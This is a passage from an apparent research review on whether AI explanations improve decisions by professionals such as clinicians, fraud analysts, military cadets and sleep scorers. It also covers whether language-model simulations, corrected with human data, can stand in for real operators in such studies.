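The fraud studies found something similar with professionals. In the second study, analysts said they were sure of 12 per cent of their decisions with the data alone and 24 per cent with the model's score. With real explanations the share rose to between 27 and 36 per cent, but their decisions did not improve. They rated LIME explanations highest, although these also had the highest regret, a difference that may be due to chance. Ratings generally rose during the experiment, so some of the increase may come from growing familiarity with it.

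The analysts noticed when explanations were meaningless and rated the information much worse, even though they still had the same transaction data and score. But they didn't make measurably worse decisions or escalate more payments. Their ratings seem to have measured whether an explanation made sense, which had little effect on what they decided.

In the first fraud study, by contrast, analysts' ratings matched their behaviour on one point, speed. They liked LIME least and rated it below the other two methods for helping them decide faster. They were also slowest with it, taking 50 seconds per payment compared with 43 and 46 with the others. Self-reports can therefore help researchers find explanations that are confusing or slow to use, but they are much less useful for choosing between two plausible explanations when the aim is to catch errors.

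### Experts and lay people

Studies of AI explanations often use substitutes for the real users and tasks. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of studies of heat maps, found that at least 62 per cent of the studies tested lay people and only 9 per cent tested experts in the field. Most of the studies used images that anyone can classify, such as pictures of everyday objects.

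To find out whether expertise matters, researchers need experts and lay people to do the same task with the same explanations. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) included both groups, but the experts diagnosed skin diseases and the lay people played Blackjack. If an explanation helped only one group, the cause could be the people or the task.

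Some comparisons suggest that tests with lay people can miss effects that would appear with experts. *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022) describes one such result, which concerns trust rather than decisions. In that study, by Bayer, Gimpel and Markgraf, explanations increased trust in a system among experts but not among non-experts.

Expertise also varies within a profession. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) studied physicians, some of whom were not experts at the task, and found that these non-experts benefited from explainable advice when it was correct. This leaves open whether explanations would help them reject incorrect advice. Whether such physicians are stand-ins or operators depends on the hospital. If emergency doctors read X-rays at night, they are the operators, and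 a test with only radiologists would recruit the wrong people.

A study design that works for lay people may not suit experts. *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024) points out that skilled people with unlimited time may gain little from an AI. On one of the tasks it discusses, experts average 94 per cent accuracy alone. The paper recommends testing experts under time limits, because an AI could still help them decide faster. A researcher who replaced online workers with experts and changed nothing else might wrongly conclude that the tool was useless.

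Tests with stand-ins can also correctly show whether explanations help. In a supplementary experiment in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), non-experts looking for defects scored 6.3 percentage points higher with an explained AI than with an unexplained one, consistent with the overall finding stated in the paper's title. They followed the explained AI's accurate assessments slightly more often and were better at overruling its mistakes. Lay people may be reasonable substitutes for operators when a task depends mostly on careful looking, which they can do after a little instruction, but this is less likely when an operator's doubts come from years of experience with similar cases.

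### Members of the public and military cadets

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied military decisions using members of the public. It asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants classified ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still being tested.

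People with the least background in AI (knowledge, familiarity and experience) changed their answer after AI advice an estimated 20 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 25 per cent for those with more background and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn concluded that people who know a little about AI are the most likely to rely on it too much, but their measure counts switches to both right and wrong answers.

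The two researchers gave several reasons for testing the public. Fairly junior personnel would do this kind of identification, and AI is too new for senior officials to have decades of experience with it. They also saw "no reason to assume there are differences" between the public and people who identify aircraft in a real security situation. They later helped to test this assumption that the two groups behave alike.

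Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of the easier rounds with AI advice, and the survey group in 9.0 per cent. Those figures include rounds in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8 and 18 per cent, after adjustment for differences such as age, sex and practice scores.

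The public's responses were therefore a poor guide to how often cadets would follow bad advice. Testing only the public would also have missed how cadets used information about the adviser's testing. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still being tested, while matched members of the public changed theirs about equally often for both.

The earlier survey correctly suggested that people with a strong background in AI would switch less. The cadets had a stronger background and did switch less. But this did not explain why they followed wrong advice less often, since the difference between the groups remained after the researchers controlled for background.

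Skill at the task may be part of the reason. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, cadets got 77 per cent right and the matched public 52 per cent, barely above chance. People who can't recognise an aircraft have little reason to stick to their own answer. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the gap, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. The groups also differed in nationality, and the surveys took place in different years, 2022 and 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that the time difference matters little because the aircraft task did not change, but public experience of AI grew considerably in those years.

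The paper also reports that the public rejected correct AI advice in 45.1 per cent of rounds and cadets in 44.4 per cent. These figures probably don't measure rejection. The number of rounds in the calculation is about what it would be if every easier round with AI advice were included, even those in which the advice matched the participant's first answer. If so, a participant who answered correctly, received matching advice and kept her answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

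Cadets are also stand-ins, because they have not yet served as officers. Kahn and colleagues say there has been little research on how military personnel use AI advice. They cite earlier work by Lushenko and Sparrow in which some military participants trusted AI in theory but were conservative about how to use it. Such attitudes are not evidence of how officers respond to a wrong recommendation. Kahn's team wants to repeat the experiment with non-commissioned officers and officers later in their careers. Experience could make them better at spotting a wrong identification, or it could get them used to accepting what the screen shows, as it seems to have done for some Patriot crews.

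Experience may matter among real operators too. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) reports from interviews and design sessions that detailed explanations could slow experts down, while short ones gave trainees too little guidance. One participant designed a separate version for each group. These are opinions about what would help, but researchers can test them by separately reporting the errors that trainees and experts catch.

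## Can language models stand in for operators?

Operators are scarce, but a language model is always available and can answer thousands of trials in a day. Some researchers therefore use language models as simulated participants, prompting them to answer as a human participant would. If the models' answers matched operators' answers closely enough, a developer could test every new version of a tool overnight.

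### How a simulated study works

*ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) used language models as the participants in forward simulation. In one task, a classifier labels short biographies by profession. The explanations group patterns in the classifier's internal activity into "concepts" and show each concept as the words that activate it most strongly. One concept, shown as "attorneys", "attorney", "lawyers", "lawyer" and "counsel", is easy to interpret, but another mixed "faith", "elizabeth", "henry", "kelly" and "london".

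In the full version of the procedure, the language model first receives a description of the task and the concepts that matter most for each profession. It then receives 20 biographies with the classifier's labels and the concepts behind each label. Finally, it receives 20 new biographies without labels or explanations and predicts how the classifier labelled them. Its score is the share it predicts correctly. The classifier had mislabelled half of the 40 biographies, so a language model that simply worked out each person's real profession would score about 50 per cent. Researchers repeat this with different kinds of explanation and rank the explanations by score.

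The main experiment collected over 460,000 predictions across more than 23,000 combinations of data, classifier, explanation and prompt, for about $7. A person making one prediction a minute would need nearly four years of full-time work. In a smaller comparison, three language models ranked the explanation methods similarly and put the same one first. But language models can agree with one another and still differ from people, and Poché and colleagues concede that there is "no actual proof" that human participants would produce a similar ranking.

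One result suggests why language models might not be able to stand in for operators. When the professions had their real names, explanations made no detectable difference to the score, apparently because the language model relied on information about surgeons and lawyers from its training. Explanations helped only after the researchers replaced the names with labels such as "Class_0". A battle manager already knows what "hostile" means and has her own view of how hostile aircraft behave, so a test that hides such names may favour explanations she would not need.

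Poché and colleagues cite *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that simulated participants resemble real ones. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues gave seven language models an experiment that Celar and Byrne had run with people. Participants saw an app's predictions about whether a driver was over the alcohol limit, or whether an unfamiliar chemical was safe. The explanations either named a cause or described what would have changed the result. Participants rated the explanations, predicted the app's output in new cases and said how confident they were.

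The best language models matched the human study on six of nine statistical outcomes. They matched all the outcomes for predictions and did worst on confidence. Poché and colleagues describe this as "high correlations with human performance", which is too strong. If each outcome were a coin toss, a model would match six or more of the nine about a quarter of the time, and trying seven models made it more likely that at least one would. The human study may also have been in the models' training data. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues say their method can't measure real trust, such as a clinician's.

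### Reproducing five human studies

In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) ran a broader test with 14 newer models, most of which could also process images. They adapted five published human studies, without recruiting new participants, and checked whether the models ranked the explanations in the same order as people had. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relationship and −1 for the reverse order.

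| Purpose of the explanations | People in the original study | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Persuading people to see a film | Non-experts | 0.76 |
| Teaching people to predict an outcome | Non-experts | 0.71 |
| Helping people decide when to rely on an AI | Non-experts | 0.67 |
| Helping people improve a model's training data | 70 healthcare professionals | 0.57 |
| Getting rejected loan applicants to act | Non-experts | 0.51 |

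The correlation averaged 0.65 overall and ranged from 0.31 to 0.88 across individual models. Three of the studies compared only three conditions, which makes these figures less impressive. With three conditions and no ties, the correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, and a random order would give 0.5 or more half the time.

The loan score measures how strongly a model's willingness to follow a plan fell as the plan required bigger changes, so it also doesn't measure agreement with people directly. Kenny and colleagues treat a stronger relationship as better, but the relationship was only moderate among people, so a model with a high score may be less like people.

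None of the five studies tested operators using a system's output to do their jobs. The healthcare professionals came closest, but they edited training data for a diabetes model rather than deciding how to treat a patient. The language models' agreement with them was also very uncertain. Only 5 of the 14 language models had a margin of error entirely above zero, and two ranked the explanations closer to the reverse of the human order.

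A further weakness of the adapted reliance study is that its control condition had no AI advice, so, as in the study of anaesthesiologists, it can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the advice. The original researchers had also tested reliance with biographies, but the language models classified these so well without help that explanations could do little to improve their answers. Kenny and colleagues therefore used the other task, predicting people's incomes, as their main test of reliance.

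Researchers have compared a simulated participant to a badly calibrated thermometer. Two faulty thermometers can still show which of two rooms is warmer if the difference between their errors is smaller than the difference in temperature. A language model that overestimates every score by 20 points will still rank the explanations correctly. The model can get the order wrong when its errors differ between explanations and the real difference is small. Across 26 comparisons, more models reproduced the human order when the difference in the human results was larger (a correlation of 0.54).

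A simulation of operators is likely to misjudge some explanations more than others. A language model processes the whole prompt every time, while a fraud analyst with a long queue may read a short explanation but skip a long one. The simulation would then overestimate how useful the long explanation is by more than it does for the short one. Buçinca and colleagues suspected that effort had a similar effect in their food experiment.

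More simulated trials would not fix this. Thousands of answers from one language model are more like repeated decisions by one person than decisions by thousands of people. They can give a precise estimate of what that model tends to answer without showing what battle managers would do.

### Correcting simulated answers with real ones

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of justifying simulated data. In the heuristic approach, researchers adjust the prompts or the model until its answers resemble human ones in a case where those are known, then rely on it in a new case. In statistical calibration, researchers accept that the simulated answers are wrong and use some real human data to estimate by how much.

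Hullman and colleagues argue that a language model's resemblance to people in known cases can't guarantee its accuracy in new ones. They cite Cui and others, who used language models to repeat 156 psychology and management experiments. The models reproduced up to 81 per cent of the main effects, but they also produced statistically significant results for up to 83 per cent of the effects that had not been significant in people. The second result matters for research on explanations because the correct finding may be that an explanation makes no difference, as seems to have been the case for the fraud analysts.

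Simulated answers can safely replace operators' answers directly only under strict conditions. The model must not have seen the test material in training, unless researchers sampled the test cases at random from a defined set. Its errors must also not distort the comparison between conditions. Even small errors can do this if the simulated answers are slightly too high in one condition and slightly too low in another. Checking for this requires human data, and researchers who already had enough of it would have little need for the simulation.

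In its simplest form, calibration adds the average gap between human and simulated answers to the simulated average:

corrected average = (1/N) × Σ f(xᵢ) + (1/n) × Σ [yⱼ − f(xⱼ)]

Here f(x) is the simulated answer to case x, and y is the human answer to the same case. The first sum covers all N simulated cases, and the second covers the n cases that people also judged.

Suppose an air force has recordings of 1,000 tracks that a tool mislabelled and wants to know how many of these errors battle managers would catch. A language model judges all 1,000 and catches 700, or 70 per cent. Battle managers judge 50 tracks drawn at random and catch 24, or 48 per cent. On the same 50, the model catches 36, or 72 per cent. The gap is 48 − 72 = −24 percentage points, so the corrected estimate for battle managers on all 1,000 tracks is 70 − 24 = 46 per cent.

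This is 2 points below the battle managers' own score. The language model did slightly better on the 50 tracks than on the full set, which suggests the sample was slightly easier than average. The correction allows for that.

The corrected estimate can still be less precise than one based on the battle managers' decisions alone. Suppose the battle managers and the language model both caught 21 of the 50 errors, the language model alone caught another 15, the battle managers alone caught 3, and neither caught the other 11. The margin of error would be about 15 points either way with the simulated answers and 14 without them.

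Prediction-powered inference avoids this by giving the simulated answers less weight when they predict human answers poorly. In this example, the best weight is about 0.37. The estimate becomes 47 per cent, and the 50 human decisions give about as much precision as 56 would without the simulated answers.

Published gains are similarly modest. Hullman and colleagues describe a study of moral dilemmas that added 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones. The combined data were worth at most 11,275 human decisions. The same proportional gain in a study with 12 battle managers would be worth fewer than two extra people.

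### Whether the correction can work for operators

Calibration assumes that the cases people judge represent all the simulated cases, or that researchers know how likely each case was to be chosen and can adjust for it. The language model must not have learnt from the human answers used to correct it. Researchers also need enough of those answers to estimate reliably how far the model's answers differ from people's, because the guarantees apply to large samples.

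Calibration doesn't assume that the language model resembles an operator, so differences between the two make the simulated answers less useful but need not bias the result. This helps because training, fatigue and fear of consequences probably leave few traces in text. A prompt can state that the participant has been on duty for ten hours and that a mistake could kill a friendly pilot, but the model will not be tired or have anything to lose. Hullman and colleagues also cite evidence that when researchers ask a language model to speak for a social group, its answers can resemble what outsiders expect of the group more than what members say. A simulated battle manager might likewise answer as outsiders expect a battle manager to.

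The human answers, however, must come from the right people under the right conditions. The corrected estimate describes whoever judged the 50 tracks, whether students or battle managers, and the conditions they worked in, such as being rested and in a quiet room. Kahn and colleagues' cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as similar members of the public, so using data from the public to correct a simulation of the cadets would have moved the estimate towards the wrong answer.

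Randomly sampling tracks also doesn't give a random sample of operators. Commanders may release whoever they can spare, and the 50 decisions might come from only five people. If decisions by the same person have an intraclass correlation of 0.1, those 50 decisions contain about as much information as 26 independent ones. Simulated trials do little to fix this, because measuring how much battle managers differ requires testing more of them. To compare two explanations, researchers would also need human decisions with each one, since the gap between simulated and human decisions may differ between the two.

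### Piloting a study with simulated participants

Simulated participants are easier to defend as a way of finding faults in a study before operators see it. *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS* (Hazra, Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that gives a draft questionnaire to 50 simulated people with different backgrounds. The tool looks for ambiguous questions by examining the reasoning the language model generates before each answer.

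For instance, one draft survey asked how often people encountered online content made or altered with AI. Some simulated participants answered "rarely" because they doubted they could recognise such content, and others answered "often" because they thought they could. The question didn't separate exposure to such content from the ability to recognise it. Hazra and colleagues point out that the simulated people don't have to be realistic for this to be useful, because a researcher can reread the question and decide whether the ambiguity is real.

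An operator study could have the same problem. Operators might take "Did you trust the label?" to mean either that they believed it or that they acted on it without checking. Finding such an ambiguity beforehand could save a session with battle managers that would be hard to repeat. Hazra and colleagues report that their tool produced more new and higher-quality criticisms than pilot studies with human participants did, at a similar or lower cost. Twelve researchers who tried it on their own studies found it useful. But simulated participants can't show that a screen is hard to read or that 60 seconds is too short, so a few operators should still try the study before it begins.

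Researchers can also rehearse a study's procedure with simulated participants, which can expose a missing instruction or a step that doesn't work. In *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) present a tool that turns written descriptions of studies into programs that run with such participants. In a trial, 12 social scientists reviewed 98 points that the tool had flagged as missing, unclear or conflicting in the descriptions of studies they knew. Liu and colleagues state that these runs do not replace human evidence for claims about people.

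Using simulations to choose which explanations operators will test is riskier. Suppose a developer tries 20 explanations on a language model and shows battle managers only the one that scores highest. If the explanation that works best for battle managers ranked ninth, nobody would find out. Hullman and colleagues warn that rankings are least reliable when real differences are small, and they suggest that researchers report both how they used simulations and the eventual human results. The developer could also show battle managers one or two explanations that scored badly, to check whether the simulation is discarding good ones.

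## Does understanding a system improve operators' decisions?

London and Kendall would judge an AI system by the decisions people make with it, whether or not they understand it. Experiments with doctors and other professionals can test that position only indirectly, because researchers can't control which operators understand the system. They can give one group the system's advice with an explanation and another group the advice alone, then compare their decisions. If the explanation doesn't improve decisions, either it didn't make the operators understand the system or understanding made no difference, and in most experiments researchers can't tell which.

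The comparison also needs cases where the system gives wrong advice. If the system is always right, an operator who follows it without thinking will get a perfect score.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 American clinicians, nearly nine in ten of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for imaginary patients. Each clinician judged five cases without advice and twelve with a recommendation that appeared to come from an AI. The researchers had chosen the recommendations themselves, eight right and four wrong. Five specialists had rated 24 drugs for each patient as poor (0), fair (0.5) or best (1), and a clinician's score was the rating of the drug they picked.

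Some recommendations had no explanation, and some had a placebo explanation that mentioned only the patient's diagnosis codes. Others came with four facts from the patient's history that had supposedly influenced the AI, or with experts' prescribing rules, such as favouring sedating drugs for someone with insomnia.

| Explanation | Score with right advice | Score with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
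| None | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Placebo | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Facts from the patient's history | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.39 | 0.33 |

Without advice, clinicians scored 0.36 on average. Wrong advice lowered this to 0.30, and right advice raised it to 0.38, a gain small enough to be due to chance. Across all the advised cases the average was again 0.36, so the AI did not help overall. When the advice was wrong, the wrong drug was at the top of a list of five, and the other four were all reasonable. Clinicians were about equally confident whether the advice was right, wrong or absent.

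No explanation reliably protected clinicians from the wrong advice. Clinicians scored lowest when the explanation gave facts from the patient's history, and only that score was significantly below the score without advice. But this is weak evidence that the facts did more harm than unexplained advice, because the scores for those two conditions differ by only 0.04, with a margin of error of roughly 0.07.

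Some participants may also have answered carelessly. Jacobs and colleagues recruited through social media over two days and paid each participant with a $20 gift card. The 45 people who called themselves "extremely familiar" with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5 per cent of the time, close to the roughly 4 per cent expected from picking one of the 24 drugs at random. A careful prescriber who ignored the AI should have matched its recommendations more often, because two-thirds of them were top-rated drugs. Careless answers would make any benefit of explanations harder to detect.

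*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) tested 86 intensive-care doctors with a median of 11 years' experience. Each doctor prescribed fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, in 16 cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In some cases the doctors had no advice. In others they saw what other doctors had prescribed, a dose suggested by an AI, or the AI's dose with a list of the inputs that most influenced it.

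The AI's advice shifted fluid doses by an average of 90 millilitres an hour without an explanation and 85 with one. The shift in vasopressor doses was the same with and without an explanation. Doctors rated the explanations at about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and those who rated them higher were no more likely to follow the explained advice. Several complained that the listed inputs made no physiological sense. Since doctors have no agreed correct dose for sepsis, the experiment showed how much the advice changed their doses but not whether the changes would have helped patients.

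Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave clinicians deliberately biased AI advice. Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states read nine written cases of acute respiratory failure and decided whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to *The Hospitalist*, 226 of them saw the AI's predictions with image-based explanations, and 231 saw the predictions alone.

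Accuracy was 4.4 percentage points higher with an ordinary model and explanations than without AI. With a systematically biased model, it was 11.3 points lower than without AI, and Jabbour and colleagues found that explanations did not reduce the harm. The 4.4-point gain, like the improvement in the study of anaesthesiologists, combines the effects of the prediction and the explanation. Jabbour blames the tools rather than the idea of explanation. Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* quotes her as saying that "there's still a lot to be done to develop better explanation tools".

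### Newer studies of doctors

Research on explained AI in healthcare has grown since, but much of it still cannot show whether explanations improve decisions. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues examined 274 papers on healthcare applications and found that 84 had no evaluation with users. They kept 82 user studies, in which the users could be patients or clinicians. They excluded studies that simulated the AI, as Jacobs and colleagues had done, because real models and explanation methods have limitations that affect users. But simulation lets researchers decide exactly which advice is wrong, which is hard to do with a real model.

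The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) rated only 8 of its 51 studies as having a low risk of bias. In one of those eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with an AI's prediction, then with the prediction and a heat map. Their accuracy was 82.5 per cent without AI, 87.7 per cent with the prediction and 88.5 per cent with both. The increase after adding the heat map was not statistically significant, and it might have come from looking at the scans again, since the heat map was shown last.

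Some positive results come from experiments that could not have detected overreliance. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. Any explanation, even a nonsensical one, would have improved people's accuracy if it persuaded them to accept the advice.

Two studies of intensive care used more realistic conditions and included unsafe advice. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024), doctors examined a mannequin and reviewed its patient data, and an experimenter playing the bedside nurse asked them what to prescribe for the next hour. Before the experiment, other doctors checked the researchers' ratings of the AI's doses as safe or unsafe and agreed with 93 per cent of them. Jacobs and colleagues used an online questionnaire, so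 they could not have measured the effects of a physical examination or a waiting nurse.

In the other simulation, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), doctors changed their prescription in 105 of 228 trials after seeing the AI's suggestion. Doctors whose first dose was far from the average were not significantly more likely to accept an unsafe recommendation. If that holds more widely, a hospital couldn't use doctors' unaided prescribing to tell which of them most need protection from bad AI advice.

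Language models make it harder to isolate the effect of an explanation, because a chatbot often gives its advice and its reasons in the same answer. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a randomised trial that ran in late 2023, compared physicians using a language model and conventional resources with physicians using conventional resources alone. Both groups had an hour for up to six written cases. The researchers scored the physicians' possible diagnoses, the evidence they gave for and against each one, and the next tests they proposed. This design can show whether access to the model improves physicians' work, but not whether they understood the model or would have noticed a false answer.

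*Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (2025) compared doctors' decisions before and after AI assistance. Fifty American physicians watched a video of a patient with chest pain and proposed a plan. The researchers randomly assigned them to see either a white man or a Black woman, mainly to test whether the patient's race and sex affected decisions. A before-and-after comparison alone can't separate the effect of the advice from the effect of reconsidering the case. To learn whether doctors can recognise bad advice from a language model, researchers would have to include false answers and compare doctors who see the model's reasons with doctors who see only its conclusion.

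### Professionals scoring sleep recordings

*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a full operator study. Its eight participants scored sleep recordings professionally, and all had at least four years' experience. They marked arousals in about the first three hours of real patients' overnight recordings. Arousals are brief disruptions of sleep that help doctors diagnose conditions such as sleep apnoea.

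Participants marked two recordings by hand and then revised their marks using the AI's suggestions, with explanations for one recording and without them for the other. For two more recordings, they had the AI's suggestions from the start, again with explanations for only one. The explanations included the AI's confidence at each moment and a chart of the signals that led to each suggestion.

The results were hard to judge because sleep experts often disagree about where arousals occur. Agreement between the scorers was only slightly better than chance (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.11, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement). Kraft and colleagues therefore used two standards. One was the marks made by the hospital expert who originally scored each recording, since the AI had learnt from marks like these. The other was a consensus of that expert and the eight participants.

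They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect set of marks and falls with every missed arousal and every false mark:

F1 = 2 × correct marks ÷ (2 × correct marks + false marks + missed arousals)

The eight scorers improved from 0.42 by hand to 0.56 with the AI's help when judged against the standard used to train the AI, while the AI alone scored 0.70. Against the consensus standard, they scored 0.57 both with and without help. On average, they found 51 of the 76 consensus arousals by hand and about 64 with the AI, but their false marks rose from 56 to about 90 because they adopted the AI's mistakes along with its correct suggestions.

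The consensus standard somewhat favours work by hand, because Kraft and colleagues built it partly from the scorers' own unaided marks. The training standard clearly favours the AI. The AI's real benefit may lie between the two results, but part of the scorers' improvement by the training standard came from adopting one expert's style.

The reported benefit of explanations is also less certain than it looks. Kraft and colleagues report that explanations improved performance by about 30 per cent when scorers used the AI to check their work. They calculated this figure by dividing each F1 score by the score of the AI alone on the same recording. All the scores below use the AI's training standard.

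| Condition | Scorers with AI | AI alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking, with explanations | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Checking, without explanations | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| AI from the start, with explanations | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| AI from the start, without explanations | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

Each condition used a different recording, so the ratio is meant to correct for differences in difficulty. But the AI did worse on both recordings that came with explanations, which makes the ratios for explained advice larger. Before this correction, scores were higher with explanations in the checking conditions and lower with them when the AI helped from the start. The averages were 0.57 with explanations and 0.55 without. Everyone scored the same recording in a given condition, so adding scorers would not have separated the effect of the explanation from that of the recording.

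Explanations made the AI more persuasive. When scorers checked their work, they generally added more marks if the AI's suggestions came with explanations. They rated their trust in the AI at 8.8 out of 10 with explanations and 7.3 without, compared with 8.4 for their own manual scoring. Sessions with explanations took about twice as long, partly because the instructions required scorers to study the explanations.

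All eight scorers said they understood the explanations completely. Yet Kraft and colleagues conclude that, by the consensus standard, the scorers could not reliably tell the AI's right suggestions from its wrong ones. Some still noticed useful things about the system, including one who observed that the AI relied on very different data from those a human scorer normally uses. The chart of its most influential signals ranked abdominal breathing, pulse and chest breathing highest, whereas official guidelines require an arousal to be visible in the brain-wave signal. One scorer suggested giving more weight to brain waves, which might improve accuracy more than another explanation would.

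### Seafarers and drone alerts

Studies with "operator" in their titles don't always test practising operators or their decisions. In *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, Jirak and colleagues (2026) surveyed people connected with a maritime academy about an AI assistant for avoiding collisions. About half of the 66 respondents who completed the survey were captains or officers of the watch, who are in charge of a ship's navigation during their shift. The others included students.

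Participants looked at still images from ships' navigation displays and described what they would do. They then saw the same situations with the assistant's recommendation and the importance it gave to speed and rudder. One set of images showed a simple encounter between ships and the other showed dense traffic. Participants trusted the assistant about equally in both. Most said the assistant had not changed what they intended to do.

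One would expect this whether or not the explanations were useful, because the assistant was always right and participants' own answers were mostly correct. They had little reason to change their minds and no wrong recommendation to reject. Their comments are more useful for deciding what to test next. Some worried that faulty sensors or jammed satellite signals would mislead the assistant, and one feared that the officer of the watch "would stop thinking by himself". A simulator test could include a false position signal and record whether officers notice it.

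The drone experiment by Nguyen and colleagues included wrong advice. However, its participants did not need experience protecting drones, and they reviewed past alerts rather than responding to an attack. Accuracy was highest with the dashboard of explanations, at 74 per cent, and slightly lower with the chatbot. But 14 of the 20 alerts were correct, so anyone who accepted them all would have been right 70 per cent of the time. With 19 people in each group, 74 per cent is not clearly better than that.

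The published averages allow a rough estimate of how often people accepted right and wrong alerts, assuming each decision was simply to accept or reject the tool's verdict.

| | No explanation | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right alerts accepted | 76% | 93% | 93% |
| Wrong alerts accepted | 70% | 70% | 80% |

On this estimate, the dashboard helped people accept more right alerts without accepting more wrong ones. This is a better result than the fall in self-reliance suggests, but neither reliance ratio would count people who initially agreed with a wrong alert and then rejected it after reading the dashboard, and there may have been some. The chatbot looks worse on both measures. It used the same underlying explanations, so how an interface presents an explanation may affect how closely people check it.

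Participants rated the chatbot slightly more useful than the dashboard (4.10 against 3.90) and their understanding slightly higher with it (3.78 against 3.68), so a developer relying on these ratings would have chosen the chatbot. Security staff might distrust a fluent answer more readily than these participants did, or they might welcome anything that shortened the queue of alerts.

### The pattern across 106 experiments

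Kendall proposes letting the AI decide once it is better than people, which raises the question of what people add when they work with it. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed the differences in standard deviations to compare experiments that scored performance differently.

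People working with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. Adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 when the AI was better alone, and adding the AI raised it by 0.46 when people were better alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. They cite experiments by Cabrera and others that used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55 per cent accurate, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In identifying birds, people alone were 81 per cent accurate, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. If this account is right, an operator's skill at the task may matter more than anything the system shows them.

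In Vaccaro and colleagues' pooled comparison of experiments, explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. This is evidence against assuming that any explanation will help. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers might focus less on explanations and instead study which parts of a task to give to people and which to AI. But results varied enormously between experiments, which covered many tasks and kinds of explanation and had participants ranging from doctors to students and online workers. The comparison also measures overall performance, which could stay the same even if people caught fewer errors.

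*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026), a later reanalysis of the same 74 papers, suggests a reason for the disappointing average. In most of the experiments, researchers never told participants whether their decisions had been right. Explanations were associated with people and AI doing better together than either did alone when participants got this feedback, but worse than the better of the two did alone when they didn't.

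The finding is tentative because the original experiments also differed in other ways, and the paper calls for experiments that vary feedback directly. Still, it makes sense that people need to know how their decisions turned out before they can learn which explanations are warning signs. Jacobs and colleagues prevented this learning by telling clinicians that every recommendation came from a different model. The fraud analysts also lacked the feedback they usually had at work.

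Some operators learn the outcomes of their decisions, so a more realistic study of them would include feedback and might show more benefit from explanations. Others seldom learn the outcome. A doctor who changes a dose may never know what would have happened otherwise, and an air defence crew may go years without seeing a real misidentification. These operators would have to get any feedback from training.

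### Accuracy, acceptance and rare errors

An explanation that only makes people accept more of the system's output can still raise their accuracy if the system is more accurate than they are. This fits a finding by Bansal and others, cited by Kraft and colleagues, that explanations helped only when the AI outperformed people working alone.

To help people reject wrong outputs, an explanation must give them something they can check. A radiologist can compare a marked region with the scan, but an intensive-care doctor may learn little from a list of influential inputs about whether a dose is safe. Kraft and colleagues describe work by Prinster and others in which radiologists were more accurate with explanations that pointed to features of the particular image than with explanations based on typical examples. The form of an explanation can therefore matter, although most of the experiments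 with doctors have not shown that explanations help them catch bad advice.

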